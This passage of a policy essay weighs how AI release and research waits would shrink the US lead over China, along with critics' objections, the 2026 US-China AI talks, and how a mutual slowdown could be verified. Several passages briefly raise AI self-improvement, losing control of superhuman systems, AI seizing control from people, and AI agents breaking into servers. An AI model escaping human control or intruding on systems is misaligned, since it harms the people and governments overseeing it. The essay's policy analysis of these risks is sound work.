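| All at once, for three models in a row | 8.9 months | None, with China 1.9 months ahead |
| One after another, but half of the delay passes to followers | 5.3 months | 4.3 months |
| Government access delays only the release, and older models keep working during the wait | 1.9 months | 5.1 months |

Delays reduce the lead most when they are repeated. A wait after every new model would use up the lead by the third model if it really stopped progress. Frontier companies release several models a year, so that could happen quickly.

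The last row is closer to what the proposed rules would do. The access period holds up customers but not researchers, who can keep using the previous model during the 90-day wait and so lose only the difference between that model and the new one. By the formula for limits on AI research, a 90-day wait sets research back 15 days if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast as the old one did. Adding the six-week training delay gives 57 days, or 1.9 months, which is probably still too high, since Anthropic's researchers kept experimenting while the training run was delayed.

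By the same formula, a company that trained four such models a year would lose 60 days a year to the waits. If each model made research 1.5 times as fast as the last, the company would lose 120 days a year, and a seven-month lead would last less than two years. ChinaTalk estimates that tighter controls on rented chips could add up to two months to the American lead, a one-time gain that would offset one year of waits at the lower rate.

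A fixed 90-day wait uses up little of the lead while AI helps a little with research, but much more once AI helps a lot, which is also when the wait does the most good. A law could instead tie the length of the wait to the measured lead, for example by barring the agency from extending a wait once CAISI, the government's testing body, finds a Chinese model within three months of the best American one. But companies would then have an interest in showing that China was close, and they have been good at that. The rule would have to name its measure in advance, and private tests would be better than public rankings because Chinese models do better on the public ones.

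Rules are easier to fit within the lead if Chinese developers are drafting, meaning that some of their progress depends on American models. If half of it does, any American delay slows them by half as much, and imposing the delays in sequence leaves 4.3 months of the lead. Nobody has measured the share, so a government that wants to keep its lead should not count on drafting when it decides how much delay its rules can impose.

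### Too weak, too strong, or a weapon against China

Ro Khanna thinks the plan is too weak. He wants a ban on self-improving AI, which would make the 90-day wait permanent. The November essay came closer to his position by opposing full self-improvement. His position and the essay's still differ on partial self-improvement, in which people direct the research and AI does much of the work. Every frontier company now depends on it, and an American ban would cause the longest delay of any rule considered here, at the point where a rival without the ban would gain the most.

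Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, disputes an assumption behind the plan. Amodei believes that competent operations and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that this mostly holds for today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts it of future ones without arguing for it. If no one knows how to control a system smarter than its makers, a company can fix 18,000 security issues and still lose control of it. In that case, the size of the lead is unrelated to how much slowing is enough. This is a real gap in the middle position, which sets the length of a delay by the size of a country's lead, while its supporters only hope that this will be as long as safety requires.

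People who build AI products have the opposite complaint. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called the November essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He thinks the regulator is the plan's weak point, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and says nothing about aligning the officials who could hold it back. He also expects that companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules meant for them. The Commerce Department's abrupt restriction of Fable 5 is a recent example of the first worry. An agency with open-ended power to extend waits could do the same to a company that had annoyed the president. Congress could cap the number of extensions, make the agency publish its reasons, and let a company appeal. But officials held that kind of power over Fable 5 without any new law, so refusing to pass one wouldn't take it away.

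Le Pogam's second worry is weaker for the waiting period than for most rules, because the wait applies only to a company whose new model advances the frontier. A start-up that makes videos with someone else's model would not have to wait itself, though it might get the next model later.

In its response to the September essay, the *Global Times* made plain that China sees the plan as part of a campaign to hold the country back. The Decoder, a technology news site, made a similar criticism of Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It called the essay "Cold War logic in AI clothing" because it imagines cooperation mainly among democracies that use supply chains and export controls to separate themselves from autocracies. The September plan adds talks with Beijing but keeps the export controls, so to Beijing it looks like a request to accept fewer chips, remain behind, and slow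 down as well. Amodei's answer is that a country can't risk slowing down until it is well ahead. That is a fair answer to Americans, but it gives Chinese officials no reason to sign an agreement.

### What the two governments agreed

Any slowdown longer than the lead requires China to slow down too, but the two governments have promised only to talk.

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side gave the agreement less prominence. An agency summary of the White House fact sheet, in Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, covers aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and North Korea, but not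 AI.

By September, the American and Chinese governments were describing their plans for AI in nearly the same words. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and an agreement to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets this beside matching language from China's State Council. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) call it AI. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, added that the leaders wanted to work together to prevent the misuse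 of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

Neither text mentions slowing down, limits on training, or inspection. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

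In that story, from 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest account of what the dialogue was for. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American server, Beijing might treat it as a crime by somebody unknown rather than as an incident. Unless the governments settle such cases in advance, they could spend the first serious call arguing about whether it should have been made.

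Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a person involved. He added that competition would continue, and that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep the technology under human control. Washington had published its new limits on rented chips three days before the meeting, and two Chinese ministries had objected. Reuters reported that a fourth meeting was expected in Miami in December.

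A first agreement on speed is most likely to concern human control. The first edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework (now in version 3.0), which a national standards committee issued in 2024, warned that AI might one day try to seize control from people. A ban on models building their successors with no human involvement would match what both leaders have said in public. No company can build models this way yet, so neither side would have to give up an existing capability. A mutual 90-day wait would be the natural next step, but it would be much harder to achieve.

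### Checking on each other

An incident channel carries a warning after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't lengthen the lead. To slow by more than its lead, the United States would need to know that Chinese developers were slowing too, and Beijing would need to know the same about American developers.

The rules differ in how easily a foreign government could check them. It can see when a company releases a model. It may be able to spot a very large data centre in satellite images and estimate its power use, but it can't tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers. A required wait before a company uses a new model in its research is the rule that matters most near recursive self-improvement, but it would be the hardest for the US and China to verify because it leaves almost no trace outside the company. Checking it takes someone inside with access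 to the logs, such as an embedded evaluator. It is hard to imagine Beijing letting METR into DeepSeek, or Washington letting Chinese inspectors into OpenAI, where they could learn the methods that export controls and safeguards against copying are meant to protect.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect, however. Suppose the United States and China agree to work at half speed, but China continues at full speed. If the United States takes four months to find out, China gains two months of progress on it, and a seven-month lead falls to five. The United States could then speed up again with most of its lead intact. A lead is therefore useful in a negotiation because it covers the time it takes to detect cheating. This is the best reason to think that chip controls and talks could support each other.

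China has no such lead to protect it. If the United States cheated for the same four months, the gap would grow from seven months to nine, bringing it closer to the decisive advantage that Chinese planners may already fear. China therefore needs earlier warning of cheating than the United States does, and has more to lose by trusting the other side. To get a deal, the United States might have to accept more inspection than it asked for, or offer something else that China wants, such as chips.
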